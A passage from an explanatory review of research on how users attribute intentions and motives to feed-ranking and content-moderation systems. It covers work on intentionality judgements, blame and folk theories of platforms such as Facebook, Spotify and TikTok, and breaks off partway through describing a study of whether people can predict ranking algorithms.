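# How lay users attribute intentions to automated systems, and what that does to oversight

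## What it means to attribute an intention to an automated system

Automated systems determine much of what people see online. A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks posts for each user. A moderation system combines rules, software and staff to remove, label or demote posts. When one of these systems does something unwelcome, people often explain it by what somebody wanted, as they would explain a neighbour's conduct. In psychology, an attribution is a judgement about what caused an event. The attributions discussed here concern intention, the aim behind an act, and motive, the reason for having that aim, such as profit or political bias. They affect whom people blame. They also affect oversight, the means by which users, regulators, courts and auditors detect and correct what a system does.

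Suppose that a user's posts normally reach about 2,000 people, but one about a tax bill reaches only 150. She may say that the algorithm hates politics, that the company is burying the subject, or that the owner ordered it. These claims have different targets (a piece of software, an organisation and a named person), though they can sound like the same complaint. Any one of them could be true while the others are false. The drop may also be unintended, for example because many of her readers were on holiday. Misattribution means either ascribing an intention that the target did not have or ascribing a real intention to the wrong target, and she could make either error.

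### How a post loses its audience

When a reader opens a feed, the software typically gathers candidate posts and estimates how likely this reader is to like, reply to, share or hide each one. It learns to make these estimates from readers' past behavior. To rank the posts, it multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. Real systems are far more elaborate, but an example with two posts and invented figures shows the principle. In this example, a like counts for 1, a reply counts for 10, and the penalty for a hide varies.

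| Post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of hide | Score if a hide counts −10 | Score if a hide counts −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Cat video | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.145 | 0.125 |

At the lower penalty, the tax post ranks above the cat video. If the company raises the penalty, perhaps because users have complained of unpleasant feeds, the tax post falls below it. The formula has no term for politics, but political posts as a class will still lose readers if people hide them more often than other posts.

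Moderation also affects what appears in the feed. Staff write rules, and reviewers label example posts as breaking them or not. A classifier (software that sorts items into categories) learns from these labels to estimate the chance that a new post breaks a rule. If the estimate is above a threshold set by the company, the system removes the post. If it falls within a range below the threshold, the system may send the post to a human reviewer or demote it, for instance by multiplying its ranking score by a fraction. Users call it a shadowban when the platform reduces a user's visibility without telling her.

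People therefore influence the system when they set the objective (which reactions count, and for how much), write the rules, choose the training data, or intervene manually, as when an employee puts an account on a list or overrides a score. Only manual intervention is likely to involve a decision about this user in particular. Whoever chose the weights affected millions of posts at once and may have had no opinion about any of them.

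### What would make each accusation true

Read literally, "the algorithm hates politics" requires software with an attitude to politics, and the formula above contains nothing of the kind. Engineers could have added a term that detects political content and subtracts points for it. The software would then have a function directed at the subject, though the aim would still belong to the people who added the term. (Whether an AI system can have an intention of its own depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed formal ones.)

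"The company is burying the subject" is true if people with authority to decide for the company adopted a rule, weight or threshold to make political posts reach fewer readers. Saying that they adopted it for another purpose and merely foresaw the effect on political posts is a different accusation, although ordinary speakers do not always distinguish the two.

The claim "the owner ordered it" is true only if the owner gave an instruction, gave it with the aim the user suspects, and the instruction caused the post to lose readers. The causal condition is easy to forget. An owner might tell staff to demote political posts, the staff might ignore the order, and the post might fail because readers hid it. The user would then be wrong about why her post lost readers, even though the owner had exactly the intention she suspected.

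She can observe almost none of this. What she has is a view count and its timing.

### Seeing aims in very little

People can see purpose on little evidence. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the first group, 34 women, to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. All the others described animate beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle.

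Heider and Simmel explained this agreement largely by timing and contact. Viewers took shapes that left together to belong together, and a shape that followed another to be chasing it. Heider and Simmel then showed the film backwards to 44 more women. All but two still saw human actions, but they no longer agreed on what the shapes were trying to do. In one story the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill, and in another it was a father quarrelling with his wife over their child. A drop in views straight after a political post gives users little to go on besides its timing, so they could easily agree that the drop was intended and disagree about its purpose. The parallel is limited because Heider and Simmel composed their film as a fight and a chase, and a feed has no moving bodies.

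The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that treating machines this way could be sensible. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. The physical stance works from the state of the computer's parts and the laws of nature. The design stance assumes that the computer will do what its program prescribes. Neither was practical for the best chess programs of the day, so an opponent did better to take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which assumes that the machine has information about the board and the goal of winning, and will pick the most rational move. ("Intentional" here covers beliefs and desires generally, not only doing things on purpose.) The choice of stance is practical and depends on one's role. An opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and someone repairing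 it takes the physical stance. The user with the tax post is in the opponent's position. She cannot read the code, and "it wants replies and dislikes complaints" may be the best way she has to predict what the system will do.

A description in terms of beliefs and desires can seem to fit anything. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of a lectern, which behaves just as we would expect of an agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. The lectern does not qualify as a believer because this description yields no prediction we did not already have. The user can test whether her theory that the algorithm hates politics predicts more than the theory that it avoids whatever readers hide. If it hates politics, her next political post should fail even if it is so mild that nobody hides it, and a furious post about football should do well.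 If it avoids whatever readers hide, the results should be reversed. A user who makes this comparison is using the intentional stance properly, but one who explains each new drop by a new grudge is not, because her explanations predict nothing.

### What people mean by "on purpose"

Accusing a system of acting intentionally requires more than predicting what it will do. In 1997 the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe identified five things ordinary speakers require before they call an action intentional: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to perform it, and awareness while performing it. Their participants largely agreed on which behaviours were intentional, whether or not they had first read a definition. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues repeated the study with 46 people and then with 817 in *Revisiting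 the folk concept of intentionality* (2022), and again found high agreement and no sign that a definition made a difference.

The ranking software does badly by this standard. It has a kind of skill, but it has no desire concerning politics and no awareness of demoting anyone. A company can have all five, though sometimes only by combining what different employees have. For example, a policy manager wants fewer political posts, a data scientist believes that a certain weight will produce that result, and an engineer who doesn't know either of them has the skill to change it. It is far from clear whether this combination amounts to an intention.

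People attribute some mental capacities to machines and not others. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which respondents compared pairs of characters drawn from a set of 13, including an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and the sociable robot Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity or one personal judgement. Ratings of the 18 capacities fell along two dimensions: experience, which included hunger, pain, rage, desire and joy and accounted for 88% of the variance, and agency, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought and accounted for 8%. Judgements about which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

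By saying "hates," the user attributes a feeling to the system, like rage or desire, and Gray and colleagues connect such feelings with a claim to protection from harm. "Is working to silence me" implies planning, which they connect with deserving punishment.

Other researchers doubt that there are just two dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called that conclusion premature because the scheme may capture how people think beings differ but not how they divide up mental life itself. The scale in HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* (2025) has at least three axes: positive and negative affect; moral and social cognition, including planning; and "reality interaction", which includes perception, learning and communication. The third suits a recommender system rather well, because a user can sincerely think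 that her feed notices and learns things without crediting it with any moral sense. Gray and colleagues, by contrast, put communication and morality on the same dimension.

### Side effects and the word "intentionally"

Many of the harms that people blame on feeds are by-products. A company that maximises engagement (clicks, replies, time spent) may promote angry posts because anger draws replies, even if nobody at the company wants people to be angry. If people called an outcome intentional only when someone wanted it, they would say that such a company did not spread anger intentionally.

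Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found that people often call a side effect intentional when it is harmful, even if the person who caused it did not care about it. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a company chairman approves a program that will raise profits. Half read that the program would also harm the environment, and half that it would help. In both versions the chairman says that he does not care at all about the environment and wants only profit. Among those who read about harm, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally. In a military version with 42 people, a lieutenant sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, and 77% called the harm intentional, compared with 30% for the help. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to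 6, the average blame for harm was 4.8 and the average praise for help was 1.4.

In the platform version, an executive raises the penalty for hidden posts to keep advertisers happy. The executive knows this will reduce the reach of political posts and does not care. If Knobe's result carries over, most users will say that the company buried political posts intentionally. If the same change had helped political posts, few users would give the company credit for it.

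What the 82% meant is open to dispute. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, suspected that the yes-or-no format had affected the answers. They instead asked people whether it was most accurate to say that the chairman harmed the environment willingly, knowingly, intentionally or purposefully. Only 1% chose "intentionally", while 86% chose "knowingly". Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, argued that people ordinarily apply the noun "intention" according to the agent's state of mind, but that their use of "acting intentionally" depends partly on whether the act was good or bad.

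The effect also varies with the people in the story and perhaps with the readers. In *Valence of agents and recipients moderates the side-effect effect*, Kennedy and Haigh (2021) found that it depends on how good or bad the agent and the affected party seem. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students spread over 16 scenarios. With 26 readers per scenario, that study could have missed a small difference in any one story, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as Knobe's.

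The finding from Guglielmo and Malle matters most for the tax post. "They did it on purpose" may mean "they knew and did not care". An auditor who takes the words literally will look for an order to suppress politics, find none and report that the user was mistaken, even though she may have been complaining about indifference.

### From cause to blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the Path Model, which describes the steps people take from a bad event to blaming someone.

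Blame starts when a user notices an event that breaks a norm. She must think, for example, that followers ought to see what they signed up for, or that platforms ought to treat subjects alike. Otherwise she is only disappointed. Next she asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused the event. If none did, she may be angry or sad, as people can be about the weather, but she has nobody to blame.

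According to Malle and colleagues, an agent is eligible for blame only if the relevant norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and change its behaviour accordingly. Software that computes a weighted sum can do none of this, so it should not be eligible for blame. A user who starts by blaming "the algorithm" must either settle for being annoyed or look for people to blame.

Once she has identified an agent, she asks whether it acted intentionally. If it did, she considers its reasons. A company would have some justification for demoting political posts if it wanted to stop a wave of threats, but she would blame it more if it wanted to please a government that could give it a contract. If the agent did not act intentionally, she considers whether the company had an obligation to prevent the loss and whether it had the capacity to do so. Capacity includes being able to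 foresee the event as well as stop it, so it would count heavily against the company if its engineers had tested the new penalty and seen which posts it demoted.

Blame along this second branch can be severe, and it can fall on people who did not directly cause the harm. Malle and colleagues give the examples of a dog owner whose unleashed dog bites a child and managers after a workplace accident. A ranking system is like the dog in that it cannot answer for what it does, and someone who had a duty to control it failed to do so.

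Knobe's indifferent chairman is hard to place in this scheme. If he harmed the environment intentionally, his blame depends on his reasons, and profit is a poor one. If he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally, his blame depends on whether he should and could have prevented the harm, and he plainly could have. He is probably to blame either way, so the user may not need to prove an intention to blame the company.

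The evidence for the order of the steps comes mainly from the proponents' own laboratory. In one set of experiments, they gave participants bare descriptions of bad events and let them ask any questions they liked. Participants asked mostly about causes at first, about intention once they knew an agent was involved, and about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. In another set, participants were offered different kinds of information and accepted the predicted kind fastest and most often, even with two seconds to decide. The published examples involve human wrongdoers ("Eric broke Monica's arm"), so applying this order to platforms is an inference.

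The psychologist Mark Alicke has developed a rival view, that an early dislike of the agent creates a desire to blame, which then distorts judgements of cause and intention. In one of his studies, people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues answer that participants may reasonably have inferred from the cocaine that he was driving more recklessly. They also report four studies in which people lowered their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it on hearing aggravating ones. In reply, Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* suggests that blame and causal reasoning may repeatedly influence each other.

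Even on the Path Model, prior belief can seriously distort judgments of intention. People may decide whether an act was intentional before they see any evidence, as when someone assumes that a rival group always does harm deliberately. A user who already thinks the owner is partisan is unlikely to ask whether the drop was intentional. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the model, adds that the standard of evidence for blame falls when the critic is anonymous, when the accused belongs to an out-group, and when the exchange takes place online. Complaints about platforms often meet all three conditions, though the paper presents the social shaping of blame as a hypothesis that needs more research.

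### Literal belief and convenient talk

All of this assumes that users mean what they say, but wording alone is poor evidence of belief. "The algorithm hates politics" may be only a convenient way of talking. Heider and Simmel had cut the triangles in their film out of cardboard themselves, yet they used words like "fight" and "chase" to summarize it, explaining that a purely geometrical account would be too complicated to follow. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and his advice on protecting a water pump was sound.

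Dennett thought it was hopeless to try to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that are just convenient to treat as if they do. By 1981 he held that a system is a believer if, and only if, its behavior can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. But he allowed for large differences of degree. A simple thermostat has a few states that could just as easily control the water level in a tank, and we can attribute more specific beliefs to it only as it gains more ways to sense and act on its surroundings. A basic ranking formula is near the thermostat's end of that range, since it would run the same way on songs as on posts.

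Researchers can test what a speaker believes about the system in several ways. One is to offer a plain alternative, as Guglielmo and Malle did with "knowingly". If a user drops "it hates politics" once she can choose "it lowers posts that people hide", the hatred was a figure of speech. Another is to ask about the system's capacities. Someone who says that the feed hates her but rates it as unable to feel anything was speaking loosely. A third is to look at what the user wants to know next, as in the information-search experiments. A user who asks why the algorithm dislikes politics may well mean it, while one who asks who set it up that way is already thinking about the company.

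None of these methods is decisive. Ratings are especially hard to interpret because respondents can answer figuratively there too. Gray and colleagues asked for comparisons, so their results show how people placed Kismet relative to frogs and infants, but don't establish that anyone thought the robot literally had a mind. Telling figurative from literal attributions is hardest when the target is software. It is easier for a company, where "wants" can refer to a decision that identifiable people made, and hardly a problem for "the owner ordered it", a factual claim that a record of instructions could support or refute.

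## How users form beliefs about what feeds and moderation systems are trying to do

The user whose tax post reached only 150 people will probably look for an explanation. She may compare the post with her earlier ones, ask friends whether their views have also dropped, and interpret what she learns in light of what she already thinks of the company. The result is a folk theory, a user's informal explanation of how a system works and what it is for. Some folk theories include someone's motive, while others describe only a mechanism, such as posts with pictures reaching more people.

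Researchers know about these steps mainly from interviews in which users recall how they formed their beliefs. The steps probably seem more orderly in these accounts than they were at the time, and users often go back a step when a theory stops working.

### Before there is a theory

People who do not know that software selects the posts they see cannot have a view of what it is trying to do. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) describes sessions with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, held from April to November 2013 according to Social Science Space. The sample roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something public, and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five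 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought that they missed posts only by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

These users attributed a friend's silence to the friend. The researchers showed them FeedVis, a program that listed all their friends' posts in one column and the posts that had reached their feed in another. Seven discovered that friends they thought didn't post were posting regularly. A few had thought that a friend had left Facebook. Others had read the silence as a snub. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," one said while looking at posts that Facebook had filtered out. These users had attributed the ranking system's filtering to a friend's intentions and had not considered Facebook's role.

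Of the 15 who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, seven had reasoned that there was too much material to show it all, and some had done both. Only three had learned of it from news articles or other people. The 15 opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the rest, and all of them posted. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, since Facebook shows managers how many people each post has reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Knowing about the filter may also have caused some of these differences, because people who know about a filter have more reason to look for its settings.

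Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what they had missed. By the end of the study, more than half had come to appreciate the filtering. When the researchers let them re-sort a sample of shown and hidden posts, they moved only 17% of the posts on average, though they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility. One participant later gave up Facebook, saying that it had neither shown everything nor explained what it was doing, which felt like "being lied to". Improving the ranking would not address this complaint about the company's honesty.

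The 62.5% figure is now much too old to describe users in general. *In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which many users knew that algorithms curate their feeds. Users today are more likely to suspect the algorithm first. This makes them less likely to think wrongly that a friend has snubbed them, but it can lead to other mistakes.

### From comparison to mechanism

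Once the participants in Illinois knew about the filter, Eslami's team asked them how they thought it worked. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, published a year after the first paper, sorts their answers into ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten with remarks from participants. A person could arrive at most of them by comparing posts. According to these theories, friends you interact with appear more often, and posts that many people like spread further. Plain text reaches more people than text with a photo, original photos do better than shared ones, and new friends get a temporary boost. One participant thought Facebook might just pick 20% of a friend's posts at random.

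Nine of the ten theories describe a mechanism. The exception, which the researchers called the Eye of Providence theory, holds that Facebook is "powerful, perceptive, and ultimately unknowable". One man who saw friends' very liberal posts concluded that Facebook had perceived his own politics. Even this theory attributes knowledge to Facebook more than a motive. The wording of the other nine is less neutral than their content, though. The participant who believed that photos reduce a post's reach said that "they cut down" how many people will see it, which implies that someone is doing the cutting but gives no reason for it.

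FeedVis exposed what the researchers call seams, visible hints about parts of the automation that an interface normally hides. Participants who saw the seams could develop theories quickly, and they made plans that depended on them. But when the researchers asked how they would change what appeared in their feeds, participants drew on only two of the ten theories, interacting more with chosen friends and using the settings. Eight participants could think of nothing to do. Seams made it easy to theorise but gave participants no way to check a theory against Facebook's actual ranking, which used close to 100,000 factors at the time.

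### Friends, partners and the company's finances

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues studied where people get the ideas that make up their theories of how feeds work. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at a Midwestern university about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewer put every factor a participant mentioned on a card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for their posts. In a second round, the interviewer added cards with factors from earlier research. Participants explained why they had placed each card where they did and how they knew.

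Nearly all participants (89%) had learned something from the platform itself. An exchange student ruled out location as a factor after a fair test: posts from friends nearby did not rank above posts from friends in Singapore. Another participant saw a button for hiding "content like this" and inferred that content counted in the ranking. Half combined such observations with outside information, usually from friends or the press. One had noticed in high school that likes and comments seemed to matter, and became confident years later when a boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, said the same. When a user's own impression matches what someone else says, the belief may therefore still rest only on a hunch and a rumour.

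Participants who relied only on the platform all had above-average web skills, while those who relied only on other people all had below-average skills. With 28 participants split into several groups, this pattern is suggestive at best.

Users assumed motives to explain what they could not observe. One Instagram user thought that posts by celebrities and verified accounts went to the top because "they're getting money for it". The participant could not have seen this by scrolling, and had instead assumed a corporate goal and worked out what it would imply for the feed. The same person also thought that people who rarely post get a boost when they do, and explained it by imagining the platform's reaction: "oh, this user's finally using this platform". One person's account could therefore combine a profit motive, a mechanical rule and a system that has thoughts, and it would be hard to say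 which of these the speaker meant literally.

Most participants held their theories loosely. DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories to be malleable and eight to be rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed works tripled the number of factors in the second card sort. Another stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. People with rigid theories tended to have drawn elaborate inferences from their own observations, with little input from anyone else. A survey that records only what people say the company wants would not distinguish firm beliefs from guesses that people would abandon when questioned.

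Researchers in Germany combined interviews with a survey. From interviews with 30 internet users, they derived five theories, concerning economic orientation, personal interaction, popularity, categorisation and "algorithmic thinking". They then turned the interviewees' explanations into 19 statements and put them to 331 people chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Every theory except algorithmic thinking was prevalent. That theory rested on inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do, which probably explains why it was less common. The economic theory comes closest to ascribing a motive, and the survey suggests that it is not confined to people who volunteer for interviews.

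### A buddy or a machine

Believing that a system has aims of its own is different from suspecting that the company behind it wants money. Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues studied this in Costa Rica for *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020). They interviewed 30 heavy Spotify users in 2018 and held four focus groups in 2019 with 22 more, who also drew pictures of how they thought Spotify worked.

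Two theories dominated. The first was that Spotify is a person-like being that watches its users in order to recommend music. Participants called it "my little buddy" and drew it with eyes, limbs and sometimes a smile. When they complained about it, they called it a stalker or a very annoying dude. One woman said she would rather not humanise it and proposed "an online hacker" instead. The second theory was that Spotify is a machine that improves with feedback. These participants drew boxes and circles, and spoke of training Spotify. One described deleting unwanted songs and telling the service "Not this".

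Whether they personified Spotify or saw it as a machine, participants named the same inputs: what people listen to and how often, their moods, and the characteristics of the music. Those who personified it thought it looked for what similar people liked and recommended something typical, while those who saw a machine thought it narrowed its choices until they fitted one individual. The two theories therefore lead to somewhat different predictions, but participants did not test them against each other, and some held both.

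Personifying Spotify could make its surveillance seem friendlier, since a friend who pays attention gives better advice. It could also make users more suspicious. One participant said that Spotify "wants us to be friends because he is making money" and feels nothing behind his smile. She ascribed the company's profit motive to the character, and in her account the two were the same. Users who hold the machine theory ascribe no motive to the software, but they may blame themselves for bad recommendations if they think that good ones depend on good training. Cotter and colleagues describe this reaction to recommendation errors more generally, with people concluding that they did not behave enough like a person with their interests.

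Siles and colleagues attribute the choice of theory partly to local culture. They argue that Costa Ricans value harmony in social relations and so object to a "friend" who offers too much unrequested advice. They also suggest that surveillance seems less threatening in a country that abolished its army in 1948 and has no history of mass data collection by the state. These are reasonable interpretations, but the study had no comparison group in another country, and plenty of people outside Costa Rica dislike pushy recommendations. Occupation didn't determine the choice either, since some engineers personified Spotify and some artists treated it as a system.

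*Does the User Have A Theory of the Recommender?* (2022) also found, through interviews, that users interpret a recommender system's knowledge, reasoning, motivation and beliefs. The study borrowed its framework from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. It therefore set out to look for mental states, so its categories should not count as independent evidence that users believe recommenders have them.

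### Messages meant for the viewer

Some TikTok users treat a recommendation as a message. The app opens on the For You Page, a stream of videos chosen by software, many from accounts the viewer does not follow. In one popular genre, the speaker tells viewers that if they are seeing the video, it was meant for them. The actress Natalie Morales captioned a story about her career "If you're seeing this the algorithm wants you to follow your dream".

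Cotter and colleagues call the underlying belief algorithmic conspirituality. The term comes from "conspirituality", a blend of conspiracy thinking and New Age spirituality in which nothing happens by accident and everything is connected. In one of their examples, a woman tells viewers that they asked her to bring them a reminder when they needed it, and that they should not live in fear. She points out that she has added no hashtags, caption or music, which would have helped the software direct the video. In another, a woman also uses no hashtags and urges viewers to avoid miserable people. One commenter, who had just quarrelled with someone, seemed pleased and took the video as proof that TikTok "heard it all".

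The purpose in these cases is kind, but it is hard to tell whether it belongs to the algorithm, to fate working through the algorithm, or to the speaker. Even when a video has no hashtags, there may be an ordinary explanation for why it reached someone, because TikTok's software also uses what people watch, like and share, and especially how long they spend on each video. Like the belief that Dennett imagined for his lectern, the claim that a video was meant for its viewer predicts nothing that could turn out false. Only people who see the video can judge whether it was meant for them, and those who feel nothing scroll on without comment.

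No one knows how many people sincerely believe this. Cotter and colleagues collected videos from their own feeds, narrowed them to about ten and analysed three. They suggest that belief ranges from the sacred to the secular, and that in the secular version people overestimate what data analysis can infer. Some uses are plainly commercial. One video they reproduce is a sponsored post for a sweepstake run by the retailers Sephora and Kohl's.

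### When a post is removed

A user whose post is removed knows that something was done to it, whereas a user whose views drop may not. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, and only 18% accepted that it was appropriate. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, drew on the theories that 519 moderated users had formed, and the harm they described, to argue that moderation should be designed to educate people instead of punishing them. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, used 380 responses from moderated users to identify where information was missing. Without that information, users have to guess why they were moderated.

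*Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study of how users form these beliefs. It draws on interviews with 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender and sexual minorities who had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disputed. "Platform spirit" is a user's understanding of what a platform is for and what it is supposed to do. Users form it from what the company says and does, which features it offers, and what they use the platform for. One participant first thought that Instagram's pronoun field showed support for transgender users. After Instagram took no action against people who used the field for mockery, the participant decided that it was for show.

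Some explanations in these interviews involve no motive. Facebook removed a transgender man's photographs of his surgery as nudity, although its rules make an exception for such pictures. He concluded that the software could not tell the difference, and acknowledged that humans could not check every post. Another participant noticed that Twitter left up transphobic slurs in languages other than English, and attributed this to neglect by an American company that had not considered other countries.

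Others inferred a motive by comparing accounts. Instagram removed one woman's swimsuit selfie as lewd but left up advertisements with more scantily dressed models. She concluded that Instagram tolerates such images when they make money for a company. Her comparison does show that something differed between the two cases, but Instagram might review advertisements through a separate process, in which case the difference could exist without anyone having weighed the revenue. A TikTok user reasoned that large accounts get away with more because they bring traffic, and that large accounts mostly belong to white people, so TikTok favours white creators. If both premises are true, white creators will fare better on average, but the motive in this argument is traffic and the racial disparity is only an effect, a distinction that the word "favours" blurs.

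A participant whose topless photograph had been removed thought Instagram's nudity rules were biased because cisgender, heterosexual people had written them, though not "necessarily" with "malicious intent". The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Instagram's owner Meta, later overturned the removal of two fundraising posts for similar surgery and told Meta to clarify its policy. Another participant, who had received hostile comments after posting about Black Lives Matter, wondered whether her opponents had reported the post in large numbers to trigger an automatic removal. If so, the hostile intention behind the removal would have been theirs rather than that of anyone at Instagram.

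DeVito's earlier work found that folk theories could damage a user's view of a platform. Mayworm and colleagues found that users also drew on their low opinion of a platform when forming new theories. On Malle and colleagues' account of blame, a prior belief like this can lead people to decide whether an act was intentional before they see the evidence. A bad reputation may be deserved, and users can reasonably take it into account. But they risk using the same removal twice, first to form a low opinion of the company and then to confirm the theory that the opinion suggested.

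Acting on a theory can also keep users from testing it. The most common response among the 24 was to replace words they thought would get a post removed with slang, abbreviations or deliberate misspellings. When a disguised post stays up, the writer may credit the disguise without knowing whether the plain version would have stayed up too.

All 24 participants thought platforms were biased against marginalised users. The researchers recruited people who belonged to such groups and objected to a removal, so the study shows how this belief develops but not how common it is.

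### The same suspicion on both sides

After the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, Martin Riedl, Zelly Martin and Samuel Woolley (2023) interviewed 19 American activists, some opposed to abortion and some in favour of abortion rights. Both groups thought platforms censored them for their beliefs. The researchers call this ideological suspicion, a general assumption that ideology motivates platforms' decisions.

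The two sides offered different evidence. Miller (2024) reports in *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* that many anti-abortion activists believed the platforms supported abortion rights, and pointed to permanent bans, especially on TikTok. They often took a sudden drop in engagement as confirmation of a shadowban. Abortion-rights activists complained that they struggled to place advertisements while their opponents did so easily, and many thought shadowbans had got worse after the Court's draft decision leaked. Each side tended to see visibility as a fixed quantity that the other was taking.

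The two groups contradict each other if both claim that the same platform, over the same period, favoured the opposing side overall. But they may both be right about different platforms or different decisions. They could also both be right that they lost reach and wrong about the reason. A platform that demoted every post about abortion to avoid controversy would hurt both sides, and so would the formula in the tax-post example if readers often hid posts on the subject. An activist notices her own side's losses and sees the opponents' posts that were still shown. Riedl, Martin and Woolley did not investigate whether any shadowbans had occurred.

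### Trying to prove a shadowban

Some users try to find out. Daniel Delmonaco, Mayworm and their colleagues studied people from different races, genders and sexual orientations through surveys and interviews. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes what they call "collaborative algorithm investigation", in which users test one another's suspicions and report back. This makes it possible to see what other people's screens show, which no individual can do alone. (Major platforms have distanced themselves from shadowbanning or denied that they do it.)

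When users ask friends to help test whether a platform is suppressing their posts, the strength of the evidence depends on what the friends check. One participant in Mayworm and colleagues' study suspected Facebook of suppressing posts about transgender politics and asked friends to like them. Few did, and the participant "vaguely attributed" this to suppression. But friends may see a request and ignore it. Asking whether the post appeared in their feeds would be a better test, though a ranked feed leaves out many of everyone's posts. The evidence would be strongest if friends searched for the post by name and could not find it, while similar posts from other accounts came up, because ordinary feed ranking would not easily explain that.

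Even a convincing test of this kind would show only that the platform had treated the post differently, not whether an employee had singled out the account, a classifier had misread a word, or other users had reported it. Members of the group can work together to detect a restriction, but they are no better placed than a lone user to tell why it exists.

### Who is supposed to want what

The theories in these studies differ both in what they ascribe and in whom they ascribe it to.

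| What the user believes | Whom or what she holds responsible | Motive ascribed |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts | Ranking software | None |
| Spotify improves as you train it | Software and the user | None |
| The filter cannot tell permitted surgery photos from nudity | Moderation software | None |
| A friend has stopped showing me her posts | The friend | Distance or dislike |
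| Opponents reported my post to get it removed | Other users | Hostility |
| The rules suit the people who wrote them | Staff who write policy | None, or indifference |
| Celebrities and advertisers get special treatment | The company | Profit |
| The platform suppresses my side | The company | Ideology |
| Spotify is a buddy who watches me | Spotify as a character | Helpfulness, sometimes greed |
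| This video was meant for me | The algorithm, or fate | Benevolence |

Users' theories about Facebook mostly describe mechanisms, while motives are much more prominent in the moderation interviews. Removal may well provoke more suspicion than ranking because it plainly harms the user, and Knobe found in his chairman experiment that people more readily call a harmful side effect intentional than a helpful one. But Eslami's team showed ordinary users a sorted list and asked how the sorting worked, whereas Mayworm and colleagues asked people with a grievance how a removal might relate to their identity. No one in these studies asked the same users both questions, so the contrast may come as much from the interviews as from the systems.

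### When a folk theory is accurate

Interviews cannot show whether a user's theory is right, because the interviewers usually do not know how the platform works either. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) by writing the algorithms themselves. They assigned each of 1,250 Americans to one of 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants saw a feed ordered from the highest-ranked post to the lowest and practised with feedback. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

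The researchers expected people to succeed only when an algorithm met three conditions. It must be *available*, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind, as likes do and the proportion of commas does not. It must be *compact*, so that people can hold it as a single idea. "Engagement" qualifies even though it has several ingredients, but likes minus toxicity plus recency does not. And it must be *aligned*, in the sense that the software and the person apply the idea in the same way. (This has nothing to do with the alignment of AI with human values.)

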